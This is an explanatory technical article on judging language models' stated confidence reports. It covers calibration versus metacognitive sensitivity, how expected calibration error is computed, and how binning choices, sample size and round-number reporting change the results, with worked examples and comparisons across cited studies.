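# Calibration error and metacognitive sensitivity in language models' confidence reports

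## Confidence reports and the two ways to judge them

A confidence report is a number that a language model gives when asked how sure it is of its answer. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" and give its confidence as 95 out of 100. Research papers often call this "verbalized confidence". It is easy to ask for, and it seems to be what a person would want to know before acting on the answer.

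Researchers judge a model's numerical confidence reports by two standards. The first is calibration, which requires confidence to match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. The second is metacognitive sensitivity, which requires confidence to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. (Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.) A model can meet one standard and fail the other.

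### From a question to a list of pairs

A researcher asks the model a question, the model gives an answer and a number rating its confidence, and someone marks the answer right or wrong against a known solution. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, used a typical prompt, which gives the question and answer choices, then asks for a confidence rating as an integer between a lower bound meaning "no confidence at all" and an upper bound meaning "absolute certainty". The reply has one line for the answer and one for the integer. Small choices of wording matter. When Dai and Wang left out the demand for an integer in pilot runs, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90", which are awkward to score.

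Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, borrowed a prompt to ask the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Some studies use verbal categories such as "almost certain" and then convert them to numbers.

A test of a thousand questions produces a thousand pairs, each made up of a confidence rating and a mark for the answer. Calibration and sensitivity are properties of the whole list, so neither a single pair nor one overall rating is enough to establish them. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 90% of a history test right, and it gets 60%. It may give high ratings to everything, or it may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and we can't determine which from those two figures. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*,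 a guide to methods for studying human subjects, raise this objection to studies that ask people for a single rating of their own memory.

The calculations don't depend on how the confidence numbers were produced, so they work for students, weather forecasters and language models alike. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a model has anything like a person's feeling of certainty. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) mention the view that apparent metacognition in these models is a by-product of patterns in their training data. Someone who holds that view can still ask whether the numbers are useful.

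### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model's confidence can be stated or calculated from token probabilities. Stated confidence is text that the model writes when asked how confident it is. Token confidence comes from the way the model generates its answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before producing each one. Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers do not automatically score lower.

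Results for stated confidence need not hold for token probabilities, and Kim and Kang point out that studies comparing the two have disagreed about which is better calibrated. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the stated number is more than a readout of token probabilities. A study's title may not show which kind of confidence it used. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a token log-probability, though its title suggests a study of what models report about themselves. Stated confidence gets so much attention largely because, as Kumaran and colleagues note, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, so outsiders can only ask a model how confident it is.

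### Putting reports on one scale

Before anyone can compare a report on a 0–20 scale with one on a 0–100 scale, the two need a common unit. The usual step is to rescale each report to run from 0 to 1. For a report c on a scale from l to u,

normalized confidence = (c − l) / (u − l)

Rescaling to the 0–1 range turns a report of 15 on a 0–20 scale into (15 − 0) / (20 − 0) = 0.75. The calculation uses both bounds of the scale, so a report of 90 on a 60–100 scale also becomes (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.75.

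Normalizing reports made on the same scale doesn't change their order. But comparing a normalized report with a success rate assumes that three quarters of the way up the scale means a 75% chance of being right. That assumption is fair for Kim and Kang's prompt, which asks for a probability outright. Dai and Wang's prompt labels only the two endpoints in words and doesn't define the values in between.

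Even the lower endpoint is ambiguous. One of Dai and Wang's tests is MMLU, an exam with four choices per question. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a calibrated report for it would be 0.25. But "no confidence at all" is also a natural description of a blind guess, and the prompt defines that as 0. In discussing people's confidence, Fleming and Lau make the general point that a rating of "4" means little outside its own experiment, while a probability of 0.7 can be checked against outcomes.

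### Calibration: the weather forecaster

The standard illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster. If it rained on about 60% of the days when she gave a 60% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. The same check can be made for her 10% and 90% days. A single 60% day is no evidence of whether she is calibrated. For a language model, answers take the place of days, and a correct answer takes the place of rain. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a person or model that reports 75% confidence across a set of answers, in which case 75% of those answers should be right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident, and if more are, it is underconfident.

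"Calibration" is also used in a looser sense. The psychology review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes a version in which participants estimate the share of a whole test that they got right. Someone who believes she remembered 75% of a set of face–name pairs, and did remember 75%, counts as calibrated. This standard is much weaker than the forecaster's because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a model might give half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and get 70% of them right, then give the other half a confidence of 0.6 and get 80% right. Its average confidence and average accuracy would both be 75%, even though its confidence is 20 points too high on one half and 20 points too low on the other. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual score in machine learning, partly avoids this problem by comparing confidence with accuracy inside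 separate bands of confidence.

### Sensitivity: the student who knows her guesses

A student might write "sure" or "guess" beside each of her exam answers. If nearly all her mistakes are marked "guess", she has high metacognitive sensitivity. If "guess" appears as often beside right answers as beside wrong ones, she has none. Her sensitivity doesn't depend on how well she predicts her grade. She could expect a 90, get a 60, and still have known which answers were likely to be wrong.

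Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's numerical confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The most common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Meta-d′, a measure from psychology, expresses the same separation in the units psychologists use for performance on the task itself.

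The student, like the forecaster, can also be miscalibrated. Liu and colleagues cite research on students who overrate what they know and prepare too little, and on others who underrate it and spend their effort inefficiently. A student with good sensitivity might make either mistake about how long to study, but she would still know which material she needs to study most.

### Type 1, type 2 and a tangle of names

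Psychologists call the task itself type 1 and the judgment about one's own answer to it type 2. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave models the type 1 task of deciding whether the sentiment of a sentence, or part of one, was positive or negative. For the type 2 task, the models then rated their confidence in that decision on a five-point scale.

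A type 1 response is judged by whether it is right about the sentence, and a type 2 response by whether it is right about the type 1 response. A model that calls a cheerful sentence negative has failed at type 1, but if it gives that answer the lowest confidence rating, it has done well at type 2. Dai and Wang treat the confidence report as a type 2 judgment about a type 1 decision in all their experiments. The two levels are distinct but not independent, because type 1 performance limits how much there is for the confidence rating to detect.

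Psychology and machine learning studied these properties separately for a long time, and each field has its own words for them.

| Property | Names in psychology | Names in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| How well the task goes | type 1 performance, cognitive sensitivity | accuracy |
| Whether confidence matches the success rate | calibration, type 2 bias, metacognitive bias, over- or underconfidence | calibration |
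| Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | metacognitive sensitivity, type 2 sensitivity, metacognitive accuracy, reliability | discrimination, failure prediction |

Several of these terms are easy to misread. "Metacognitive accuracy" means sensitivity, not the share of correct answers. "Reliability" appears in Fleming and Lau's list of synonyms for sensitivity, but a "reliability diagram" in machine learning plots calibration. "Bias" has two senses even within psychology. Fleming and Lau use it for the tendency to give high confidence ratings, all else being equal, which one can measure without knowing how many answers were right. The aging review uses it for the gap between believed and actual performance, which is closer to calibration.

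The same confusion appears in current work on language models. Liu and colleagues' survey at one point lists AUROC among "typical calibration measures", although AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values and would stay the same if every value were halved. It is therefore worth checking which score was used to support a claim that a model is "well calibrated".

### What people and systems do with the numbers

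Language models increasingly act as advisers, and Steyvers and Peters argue that users need some signal of when the advice is dependable. Software also uses confidence reports. Dai and Wang list three uses: deciding when a model should abstain, triggering a second attempt at low-confidence answers, and telling users how far to trust a response. How much calibration and metacognitive sensitivity each matter depends on the use.

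Suppose an office uses a model to extract figures from a thousand invoices but has staff time to check only a hundred. A sensible rule is to check the hundred with the lowest confidence. This rule uses only the order of the confidence reports, so it depends on the model's sensitivity and would work just as well if the model were very overconfident. If the model had no sensitivity, the rule would be no better than picking a hundred invoices at random.

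When there is no fixed budget for checks, the decision to check an answer depends on the level of the reported confidence. If a check costs 1 euro and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs 20 euros, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20, so the rule is to check any answer with confidence below 0.95. If the model reports 0.97 for answers that are right only 80% of the time, the rule leaves all of them unchecked, at an average loss of 4 euros each, when a check would have cost 1 euro.

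Servajean and Servajean also describe using stated uncertainty to help decide between conflicting predictions from several people or AI systems. Choosing the more confident prediction makes sense only if a 0.9 from one source means roughly the same as a 0.9 from another. Both sources must therefore be calibrated, which is hard to achieve if they are AI systems from different companies.

They also say that poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret the number, and that zero sensitivity makes it "entirely uninformative". The second claim is slightly too strong. If a model reported 0.8 for every answer and was right 80% of the time, the user could still use its reports to estimate how many answers were wrong, though not which ones.

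Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should say "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing. If a confidence threshold determines which cases the system passes on, poor sensitivity sends the wrong patients to the clinician, and poor calibration puts the threshold in the wrong place, so the clinician sees far too many cases or far too few.

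## How expected calibration error is computed

Perfect calibration means that confidence matches the success rate at every value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote this as a condition:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Expected calibration error (ECE) approximates the average distance between each confidence value a model produces and the success rate of the answers given at that value. A finite test usually has too few answers at each value to measure this distance directly. For example, a test of a thousand questions may contain only one answer at 0.83, and that answer is either right or wrong. ECE therefore pools answers with similar confidence, so that each pool is large enough to have a meaningful success rate.

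### The procedure and its formula

The calculation starts from a list of N answers, each with a confidence report and a mark of right or wrong.

1. Normalize each report to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins of equal width, and put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin, calculate the accuracy (the share of its answers that are correct) and the mean confidence.
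4. Take the gap between those two numbers, dropping the sign.
5. Multiply each gap by the share of all answers that fall in its bin, and add up the results.

As a formula:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b = 1 to B, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is their accuracy and conf(b) is their mean confidence. An empty bin adds nothing. The score is 0 if accuracy equals mean confidence in every bin, and it can't exceed 1. Many papers report it as a percentage.

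When a report falls exactly on the boundary between two bins, Guo and colleagues put it in the lower one. With ten bins, a report of 0.90 goes in the same bin as 0.85, not 0.95. Their definition, read strictly, has no bin for a report of exactly 0, so a program has to add it to the first. These details matter more for language models than for most classifiers because language models so often report round numbers, and changing the bins can change the score.

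ECE is usually traced to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), though the same three researchers had introduced it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They were working on ways to correct an existing classifier's probabilities and needed to score the results. Their classifiers sorted cases as positive or negative. Within each of ten bins, the researchers compared the mean predicted probability of "positive" with the share of cases that were positive.

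In 2017, Guo and colleagues changed the binned quantity to the probability that a network assigns to the class it chooses, and compared this with the share of choices that were right. If a classifier gives a tumour a 0.1 chance of being malignant, the 2015 version compares 0.1 with the share of malignant tumours among those given similar probabilities. The 2017 version treats the same output as a prediction of "benign" with confidence 0.9.

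Studies of confidence reports follow the 2017 version, as Dai and Wang do with ten bins. With language models, though, answers can also fall in the low bins, because a model can give an answer and then report a confidence of 0.1 in it, whereas a network that picks the more probable of two classes always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in its pick.

### An example with 200 answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 55, 75, 85 or 95 on a 0–100 scale. With ten bins, each value falls in its own bin.

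| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| All | 200 | 153 | 0.765 | +0.075 | 1.00 | 0.105 |

The ECE is 0.105. Counting answers gives the same result. Confidence of 0.95 on 80 answers implies 76 correct, but the model got 64, a difference of 12. The differences in the other bins are 3, 0 and 6. Together the differences total 21 answers out of 200, or 0.105.

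The top and bottom bins have gaps of the same size, but the top bin contributes more than half of the ECE because it holds more answers. Real confidence reports can be even more concentrated in one bin. When Dai and Wang gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the MMLU exam, it reported 100 for 66.1% of its answers and got 83% of those right. If no other answers fell in that bin, the bin would contribute 0.661 × 0.17, or about 0.11, to the ECE, which Dai and Wang put at 0.14 for the whole exam.

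### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point or top of a bar lies on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model is overconfident in bins whose bars stop below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose bars rise above it. The distance from the top of a bar to the diagonal is the bin's calibration gap, which Guo and colleagues colour red. Steyvers and Peters plot a reliability diagram for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions, and its curve runs below the diagonal.

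Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The bars for a 5-layer network with a 1990s design lay close to the diagonal, while those for a modern 110-layer network fell well below it. The modern network was more accurate, with an error rate of 28% against 45%, but its ECE was higher, at 16.5% against 4.9%.

For the 200 invented answers, the four bars would have heights of 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, while the diagonal rises from 0.55 to 0.95. The chart makes it easy to see that the model's accuracy hardly rises with its confidence, which the single number 0.105 doesn't show.

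Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. In the example, the first bar is too high by 0.15 and the last is too low by 0.15. The two errors look equally serious, though the last bin holds four times as many answers. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of the confidence values above the diagram.

Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced together with ECE, is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. It is meant for high-risk uses, where one badly miscalibrated band of confidence could do harm. But MCE doesn't weight bins by size, so a handful of answers can determine it. In one test by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, a recalibrated network had an ECE of 0.54% and an MCE of 72.64%, so the worst bin must have contained fewer than 1% of the images. Guo and colleagues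 conclude that MCE is poorly suited to small test sets.

### Why ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy

Across all 200 answers, the model's mean confidence is 0.84 and its accuracy is 0.765. The gap of 0.075 is smaller than the ECE of 0.105. The overall gap can equal the ECE but never exceed it.

Write w_b for the share of answers in bin b, and g_b for conf(b) − acc(b), which is positive when the bin is overconfident. Mean confidence over the whole test is the weighted average of the bins' mean confidences, Σ w_b conf(b). Overall accuracy is likewise Σ w_b acc(b). Subtracting one from the other gives

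mean confidence − accuracy = Σ w_b g_b

ECE is the same sum with the sign removed from every term, Σ w_b |g_b|. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

In the example, the left side is −0.015 + 0 + 0.030 + 0.060 = 0.075. The underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence in other bins here, but adds to the ECE. The two sides are equal when no bins err in opposite directions. If the model had got only 8 of its 20 least confident answers right, that bin would be overconfident by 0.15 instead of underconfident by 0.15. Accuracy would drop to 0.735, the ECE would still be 0.105, and the overall gap would rise to 0.105.

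The proof works for any set of bins, provided that conf(b) is the average of the reports in the bin and not, say, the bin's midpoint. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives a version for the exact calibration error, which uses no bins. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE never exceeds the average distance between each answer's confidence and its mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For the 200 answers that average is 0.3125, so any choice of bins would give an ECE between 0.075 and 0.3125.

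The lower bound is useful for reading published results. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average across all the question sets. A model with that average confidence on a test that gets 70% of it right must have an ECE of at least 0.18, whatever bins are used. The bound also gives a range for mean confidence when a paper leaves it out, since mean confidence always lies within one ECE of accuracy. If accuracy is 0.80 and ECE is 0.05, mean confidence must be between 0.75 and 0.85.

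The bound also helps explain why an overconfident model can have a lower ECE just because the test is easier. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) resampled the predictions of question-answering systems to set accuracy at 10%, 50% or 90%. Before recalibration, ECE fell as accuracy rose, because confidence was already high and accuracy moved closer to it.

### What ECE leaves out

The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so a model with an ECE of 0.10 could be overconfident throughout, underconfident throughout, or overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. If people check only the answers below a fixed confidence threshold, consistent overconfidence lets mistakes through, while consistent underconfidence makes them spend money on unnecessary checks.

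The usual remedy is to report mean confidence minus accuracy next to the ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* does this under the name "overconfidence", and its results show why one signed number isn't enough either. On the hardest version of one task, the models' confidence was above their accuracy. On an easy version, which allowed responses a radius of 20 years, they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. Pooling the two would let the errors offset each other. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) gives an extreme constructed case in which the signed error is exactly 0 and the ECE is 60%. (Its "net calibration error" has the opposite sign, so a positive value there means underconfidence.)

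ECE and signed overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) together show how much of the calibration error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error of a two-class classifier into these two parts, and the same split works for binned confidence reports. ECE is the sum of the parts and signed overconfidence is their difference. With an ECE of 0.105 and signed overconfidence of 0.075, the overconfident part is (0.105 + 0.075) / 2 = 0.09 and the underconfident part is (0.105 − 0.075) / 2 = 0.015. Anyone can calculate this split for a published result that includes accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for the same answers.

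ECE also misses opposite calibration errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 40 answers at 0.92 confidence, all correct, and 40 at 0.98, of which 36 are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the model is underconfident by 0.08 at 0.92 and overconfident by 0.08 at 0.98. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "bucket-canceling effect".

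ECE can understate the true calibration error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) accepts this because the study compares ECEs with one another and doesn't need an unbiased estimate of any of them. That is reasonable if ECE understates the error by about the same amount for both sets of reports being compared, but it may not be if the two sets are spread across the bins differently.

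Narrower bins would separate 0.92 from 0.98, but they can't separate answers that have the same confidence. Of the 80 answers at 0.95 in the main example, 64 were correct. If 40 of the 80 were about geography and all correct, and the other 40 were about law with only 24 correct, the model would be right on 60% of the law questions where it reported 0.95. The bin adds 0.06 to the ECE regardless of how the correct answers are split between subjects.

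Some researchers have therefore proposed scoring each answer separately. The Brier score, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses alongside ECE, averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Re-Examining Calibration* proposes MacroCE, which averages the absolute difference separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two results. A confident wrong answer counts heavily in MacroCE, and other answers can't cancel out its error.

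MacroCE is an odd measure of calibration. The distance is 1 − c for a right answer with confidence c, and c for a wrong one, so MacroCE equals half of 1 − (mean confidence on right answers − mean confidence on wrong answers). A model that gives every answer the same confidence gets exactly 0.5, whether that confidence is 0.2 or 0.99 and however often the model is right. For the 200 answers, mean confidence is 0.845 on the right ones and 0.824 on the wrong ones, so MacroCE is 0.49. It is this close to 0.5 because the model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a failure of metacognitive sensitivity.

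## How the result depends on bins, sample size and marking

The ECE of 0.105 for the 200 invented answers was calculated with ten bins. With the same answers, confidence reports and marks, five bins also give 0.105, but two bins give 0.075.

With five bins, the answers at 0.85 and 0.95 share a bin. Confidence overstates the number of correct answers by 6 at 0.85 and by 12 at 0.95, so the shared bin is too high by 18. The underconfidence at 0.55 adds 3, so the calibration error is still 21 out of 200. With two bins, all the answers fall in the bin above 0.5, so the underconfidence at 0.55 cancels part of the overconfidence and the error drops to 18 − 3 = 15 out of 200.

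The same thing happens with any two bins. If they hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the answers and have gaps g₁ and g₂, then

|w₁g₁ + w₂g₂| ≤ w₁|g₁| + w₂|g₂|

A merged bin adds at most as much to the ECE as its two parts add separately, so merging bins never raises the ECE and splitting them never lowers it. The ECE changes only if one part is overconfident and the other underconfident.

This rule covers only cases where one set of bins subdivides the other. Twenty equal bins subdivide ten, but fifteen don't, because the edge at 0.1 falls inside the second of the fifteen bins. So going from ten bins to fifteen can raise or lower the ECE.

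### Cancellation and noise

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower a model's measured calibration error but never raise it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model in this case is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half, so the errors cancel.

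They also looked for the effect in a real image classifier, using 25,000 ImageNet photographs. Fifteen bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice as much. (These figures come from a version of the score that squares the gaps, but Kumar and colleagues report the same pattern for ECE.)

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which also adds error. Suppose a model reports 0.9 for every answer and has exactly a 90% chance of being right on each. Its true calibration error is 0. If a bin holds only one answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 when the answer is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, so the expected gap is 0.18. The expected gap falls to 0.07 with 10 answers in the bin, 0.024 with 100, and about 0.008 with 1,000.

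A small test makes a well-calibrated model look worse than it is because ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy. Chance makes a bin's accuracy too high about as often as too low, but both count as miscalibration. The effect is much weaker for a badly calibrated model. If its confidence is really 0.30 above its accuracy and chance moves the measured gap by 0.03 in either direction, the two movements average out and the measured ECE stays roughly correct.

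Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, describe the number of bins as a trade-off. Few bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, while many bins leave too few answers in each to measure accuracy well. If ECE rises after the bins are split, the finer bins may have exposed real errors or only added noise.

### Proposed remedies

The bins described so far have equal width. Nixon and colleagues point out that neural networks' probabilities cluster near 1, so one or two of these bins often determine most of the score while others are almost empty. To avoid this, researchers can use equal-mass bins, sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into groups of the same size. The bins are then narrower where there are more answers. Nixon and colleagues used equal-mass bins in a score called adaptive calibration error. When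 they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, it ranked methods for correcting a classifier's confidence much more consistently than scores with equal-width bins did.

Equal-mass binning still requires choosing the number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs et al., 2020) used simulations to measure how far binned ECE is from the true value at different sample sizes and bin counts, and found equal-mass bins less biased than equal-width ones. It also proposes ECE_sweep, which uses as many equal-mass bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, assuming that a dip is probably noise. The paper gives evidence that this assumption holds for modern image networks. The assumption is less safe for a language model's stated confidence, since a model might really be less accurate when it reports 100 than when it reports 95.

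Kumar and colleagues correct for the upward bias with an estimator borrowed from meteorology. It subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap, so the result for a perfectly calibrated model should average about 0. The number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than linearly as it does for the ordinary estimate.

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, uses no bins. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between confidence and correctness across nearby answers, giving less weight to those further away. The researcher doesn't have to choose the width of this smoothing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method searches for the width that equals the resulting score. Smoothing removes the sudden jumps that occur when an answer crosses a bin edge,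 but overconfidence and underconfidence among nearby answers can still cancel out. If the score is 0.08, for example, the width is also 0.08, so the method blends answers given at 0.90 with those given at 0.85 and 0.95.

The choice between binning and smoothing doesn't always matter much. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) includes both a smoothed and a binned reliability diagram for the same statistical method, and the two mostly agree.

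### Reports that crowd onto round numbers

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, whose probabilities can take almost any value. Language models' confidence reports tend to crowd onto a few round values, a pattern called discretization. Dai and Wang asked six models for an integer from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered between 78.2% (LLaMA-4-Maverick, from Meta) and 92.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google) of its reports. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported 95 for 42.1% of its answers, and Maverick reported 90 for 35.6%.

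Dai and Wang also summarize the crowding as entropy, which would be 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 values equally often. Their entropy figures are too low to fit the percentages they report, which are the better guide. On the MMLU exam, Gemini gave its most common value for 66.1% of answers, its next two for 25.4%, and other values for the remaining 8.5%. Those three groups alone give an entropy of 1.20 bits, and separating the values within them can only add to it, but Dai and Wang report 0.98.

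When confidence reports take only a few distinct values, the most common ones can fall exactly on a bin edge, so the rule for assigning edge values matters. Guo and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues put a value on an edge into the lower bin, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) and Kim and Kang put it into the upper one. The choice hardly matters for a classifier that outputs values like 0.8973 or 0.9021, but it determines the bin for a third of Maverick's answers on MMLU.

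Suppose a model gives these reports:

| Report | Answers | Correct | Confidence implies | Excess of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50 | 45 | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| 95 | 50 | 47 | 47.5 | +0.5 |

If 90 goes into the lower of the ten bins, it shares a bin with 85, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE is (7.5 + 0.5) / 200 = 0.04. If 90 goes into the upper bin, it shares a bin with 95, nothing cancels, and the ECE is (2.5 + 10.5) / 200 = 0.065. Even when the rule for edge values is stated, software can misapply it. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.7, so a report of 70 can land below the edge it should sit on.

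Dai and Wang don't say which bin a confidence value on the edge between two bins goes into. If it goes into the upper bin, a model that mostly reports 90, 95 and 100 would have nearly all its answers in one bin, and its ECE would be close to the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy.

Equal-mass bins have a different problem with discretized reports, because they may have to separate answers with the same confidence. To cut the 200 answers of the main example into two bins of 100, the researcher has to put 40 of the 60 answers at 0.85 into the lower bin and 20 into the upper one. The confidence reports don't determine which 20. If 15 of those 20 are correct, which matches the group's overall accuracy, the ECE is 0.075. If only 5 are correct, it is 0.165, more than the 0.105 from ten equal-width bins. A random split is very unlikely to be that uneven. But many programs leave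 tied answers in the order of the data file, and if the file is arranged by subject, the split may put an easy subject in one bin and a hard one in the other.

Dai and Wang calculated the ECE of two models on MMLU in several ways. The answers and confidence reports stayed the same.

| Bins | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 10, equal mass | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| 10, equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
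| 15, equal width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20, equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |

The highest figure for GPT-5.2 is twice the lowest. With 20 equal-width bins it looks worse calibrated than Maverick does with equal-mass bins, though Maverick's ECE is higher whenever the method is the same for both. The rise from 10 bins to 20 is 24% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for Maverick. (Dai and Wang's text puts the difference for GPT-5.2 at about 13%, which doesn't match their table. Elsewhere they also give the ten-bin figures as 0.07 and 0.10, without explaining the change.)

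The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE for any choice of bins, so for GPT-5.2 it is at most 0.051, the equal-mass ECE. The model's equal-width ECE is 0.082, so it must be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, with the smaller of the two contributing at least (0.082 − 0.051) / 2, or about 0.016. The equal-mass figure is lower, probably because those bins pool the rarer, lower reports, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Dai and Wang call the difference between the two ECEs purely an artifact of binning. That is right in the sense that only the bins changed, but it doesn't settle which figure is closer to the true error. Pooling the rare reports may have removed noise or hidden real miscalibration.

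### Grouping by exact value

Since the models use so few confidence values, a researcher could give each value its own bin. There would then be no need to choose bin edges or split ties, and errors at 90 and 95 could not cancel out. This also fits the definition of calibration, which applies to each confidence value separately. By the merging rule, the resulting ECE is at least as high as the ECE from any bins that keep equal reports together. In the main example, it is 0.105.

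Confidence values that a model rarely uses can inflate the ECE, because each one covers too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. GPT-5.2 used 23 different values on the 1,000 MMLU questions, and the top three covered 83.2% of the answers. That leaves 168 answers for the other 20 values, or about 8 each. If the model were perfectly calibrated and these reports were around 0.7, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.13 between confidence and accuracy for each value. The rare values would then add 0.168 × 0.13, or about 0.02, to the ECE, about a quarter of the 0.082 that Dai and Wang report.

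The correction by Kumar and colleagues suits models that output a limited number of values, but its guarantee assumes that none of those values is rare. A reasonable compromise is to give each common value its own group and pool the rare ones with their neighbours. Researchers can also estimate how much of the ECE is noise by redrawing the marks at random many times, using each answer's stated confidence as its chance of being right, and recomputing the ECE each time. The average is the score that a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get with the same reports and groups. An ECE of 0.08 is much stronger evidence of miscalibration if that average is 0.01 than if it is 0.05.

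### Kim and Kang's comparison of measurement choices

Kim and Kang found that the method of estimating ECE mattered much less than other choices. They tested five open models on four question sets, giving 20 settings, and measured the ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of token confidence. In the main comparison, they varied how they calculated token confidence and kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed.

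The largest effect came from the text placed before the answer when its token probabilities were measured. One version used only the question, and another used the full prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence. Switching between them changed the difference in ECE by 0.287 on average, and in 8 of the 20 settings it reversed which kind of confidence looked better calibrated. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732 for the same answers. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Adding an instruction to give a short guess shifted the difference by 0.175, while moving the label "Answer:" to a different place in the exchange shifted it by only 0.031.

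By comparison, replacing ten-bin ECE with one of three estimators that have no fixed bins changed the difference by 0.004 to 0.027 on average, and by at most 0.092 in any one setting. Kim and Kang also tried 5 to 50 equal-width bins, and the number of reversals stayed at 8.

This is compatible with Dai and Wang's table. Kim and Kang measured a difference between two ECEs, so anything that raises both equally doesn't affect their result. They also didn't try equal-mass bins, which produced the largest drop in Dai and Wang's figures. More importantly, their models were far worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433 for stated confidence. When a model is overconfident in nearly every bin, there is little underconfidence to offset the overconfidence, and almost any set of bins gives an ECE of roughly mean confidence minus accuracy. A change of 0.03 would hardly matter next to 0.433, but it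 is more than a third of GPT-5.2's 0.082. The choice of bins therefore matters most for models that are fairly well calibrated, and for comparisons between them.

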